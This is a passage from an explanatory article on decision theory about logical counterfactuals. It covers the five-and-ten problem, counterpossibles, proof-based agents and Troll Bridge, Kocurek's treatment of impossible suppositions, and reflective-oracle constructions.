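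People have no trouble with this choice. Someone who knows they will take the ten may make an absurd prediction about taking the five ("I'd have to be blind!"), but this does no harm because the five is the worse bill. The formal agent makes its absurd prediction about the ten. Demski and Garrabrant think that human decision-making does something here that researchers don't yet understand.

They also explain why the right answer looks so obvious to an observer. Whoever states the problem describes a universe with a gap in it and then considers different agents that could fill the gap. This already makes the outcome a function of the action, which is most of what an observer needs to solve the problem, but the agent has to find the gap from inside the universe.

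### Suppositions that contradict logic

If a program outputs 5, then "this program outputs 10" is impossible, like a false statement in arithmetic. Philosophers call a conditional that starts from an impossibility a counterpossible. Kocurek writes in *Counterpossibles* that standard theories of counterfactuals treat all of these as trivially true. "If I took the ten, I would get 10" and "if I took the ten, I would get nothing" would then both be true, so neither would help an agent choose.

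Yet some counterpossibles seem informative. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein give the example of P = NP, the claim that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. People can imagine how P = NP would break the cryptography that protects the internet, and what they imagine would still seem right if someone proved that P and NP differ.

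Soares and Fallenstein examine two ways to make such reasoning precise. One is a graph with a node for the agent's algorithm, as in functional decision theory. Building the graph requires recognising the algorithm even when it is written in another programming language, and specifying how changing one mathematical fact affects others. Soares and Fallenstein know of no satisfactory method for doing either.

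The other is a search for proofs, which doesn't require anyone to locate the agent in its environment:

1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. Starting with the best outcome, look for a proof that some action implies it, checking the actions in a fixed order.
3. Take the first action for which there is such a proof. If there is none, move on to the next outcome.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent's best outcome is 3, which it gets if it defects while its twin cooperates. No action implies that outcome, because the twin runs the same program. The next best is 2, and cooperating implies it, so the agent cooperates.

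The method requires a device that can always determine whether a proof exists, which no computer can do. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want a definition of the best action, not a practical program. They are more troubled by the method's mistakes when it evaluates other programs. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low lead to rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and a program always outputs Low. One can prove that the program doesn't output Med, so "if it outputs Med, the reward is 3" is true in the logical sense. If the method checks Med before High, it wrongly identifies Med as the program's best action.

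The method avoids this mistake when it evaluates itself. If it could prove that it won't take some action, it could also prove that the action implies the best outcome on the list. It would then have to take that action, contradicting the first proof, or take another action that it had proved implies the best outcome. So either it takes an action that really does lead to the best outcome, or it can't prove of any action that it won't take it. The five-and-ten agent can go wrong because a rejected action can look worthless to it, whereas in Soares and Fallenstein's search a rejected action looks ideal, which gives the agent a reason to take it.

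Agents that choose by proof still face a different trap. In *Troll Bridge*, a troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and the agent's proof system is inconsistent, meaning that it can prove a contradiction. The agent reasons: Suppose I cross, although I have proved that crossing leads to −10. My program would do this only if I had also proved that crossing leads to 10 or to 0, so my proof system would be inconsistent and the troll would blow up the bridge, giving −10. Therefore, if I can prove that crossing leads to −10, it does. Löb's theorem again turns this into a proof that crossing leads to −10, so the agent does not cross. As with the cosmic ray, the agent treats the unusual action as a sign that something in it is broken.

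*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* nevertheless defends conditioning with an argument about bets. If an agent's forecasts for supposed actions differ from its conditional expectations, someone can offer it a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. This argument gives little guidance about an action with probability zero, because a bet on what follows from that action would never take effect. The post also treats Troll Bridge as a real and worrying problem for agents that condition.

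Another idea is to use proof length to tell real consequences from spurious ones. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* answers a conjecture of this kind by Scott Garrabrant by constructing a pair of statements that pass the test although, intuitively, one is not a real consequence of the other.

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek argues that most agents don't need impossible suppositions. The phrase "my decision algorithm" can work like "the winner of the race", which picks out a different person if someone else wins. So when I suppose that my algorithm recommends the ten, I suppose that I run an algorithm that recommends it, which is possible if I don't know which one I run. Meulemans and colleagues' agents rely on the same kind of uncertainty.

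Kocurek concedes that an artificial agent may know its own source code, and that the problem is real for such an agent. Kocurek suggests that the agent treat an impossible supposition as a temporary change in what its terms mean, so that the name of its algorithm stands for a different function. The agent can then reason about the supposition without contradiction. But very many changes of meaning are possible, and which ones are reasonable depends on the context, so the agent can't determine what the ten-dollar bill is worth from this approach alone.

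### Counterfactuals from a reflective oracle

An agent that predicts its own choice and then acts on the prediction can create a paradox, for example by always doing the opposite of what it predicted. Reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that can predict even the programs that consult them, avoid this. If a program queries the oracle about its own action and then does the opposite, the oracle answers at random, so neither answer is reliably wrong. Meulemans and colleagues report that Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that these oracles exist, and that later work found limit-computable ones.

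One construction uses a reflective oracle to define values for actions that the agent won't take. The environment has a hidden state and, with a small probability ε, overrides the agent's choice with a random action as an experiment. The agent can tell from its observation whether an experiment is coming. The observation also encodes the hidden state, but the agent doesn't know which observations correspond to the same state.

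Suppose the ten-dollar bill may be genuine or counterfeit. After an observation that means "genuine, no experiment", the agent takes the ten, so taking the five has probability zero. To evaluate the five, it proceeds as follows:

1. It adopts a way of decoding observations and uses it to infer the hidden state.
2. It forgets the observation, and with it the fact that no experiment is coming, but keeps its belief about the hidden state.
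3. It conditions on taking the five, which now has a positive probability because of the experiments.

This amounts to setting the action, because the experiments supply the missing row of the table without changing the belief about the hidden state. The agent adopts the decoding with the highest expected reward, judged before it observes anything. That judgement requires correct probabilities for the agent's own behaviour, which depends on the decoding it adopts. The oracle makes it possible for the probabilities to be correct and for the adopted decoding to be the best one under them.

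When no experiment occurs, the agent's estimate for the action it takes is off by less than 4√ε times the largest possible reward, with probability at least 1 − √ε. If ε is 0.0001, the error is below 4% of the largest possible reward in at least 99% of cases. The bound doesn't cover the actions the agent rejects.

The construction also assumes that the reward depends only on the action and the hidden state, so nobody can react to whether the agent is experimenting. If one added the troll, the agent would learn about crossing only from experiments and would refuse to cross. The twin prisoner's dilemma doesn't fit the construction as it stands either, because its reward depends on what the agent's program does elsewhere.
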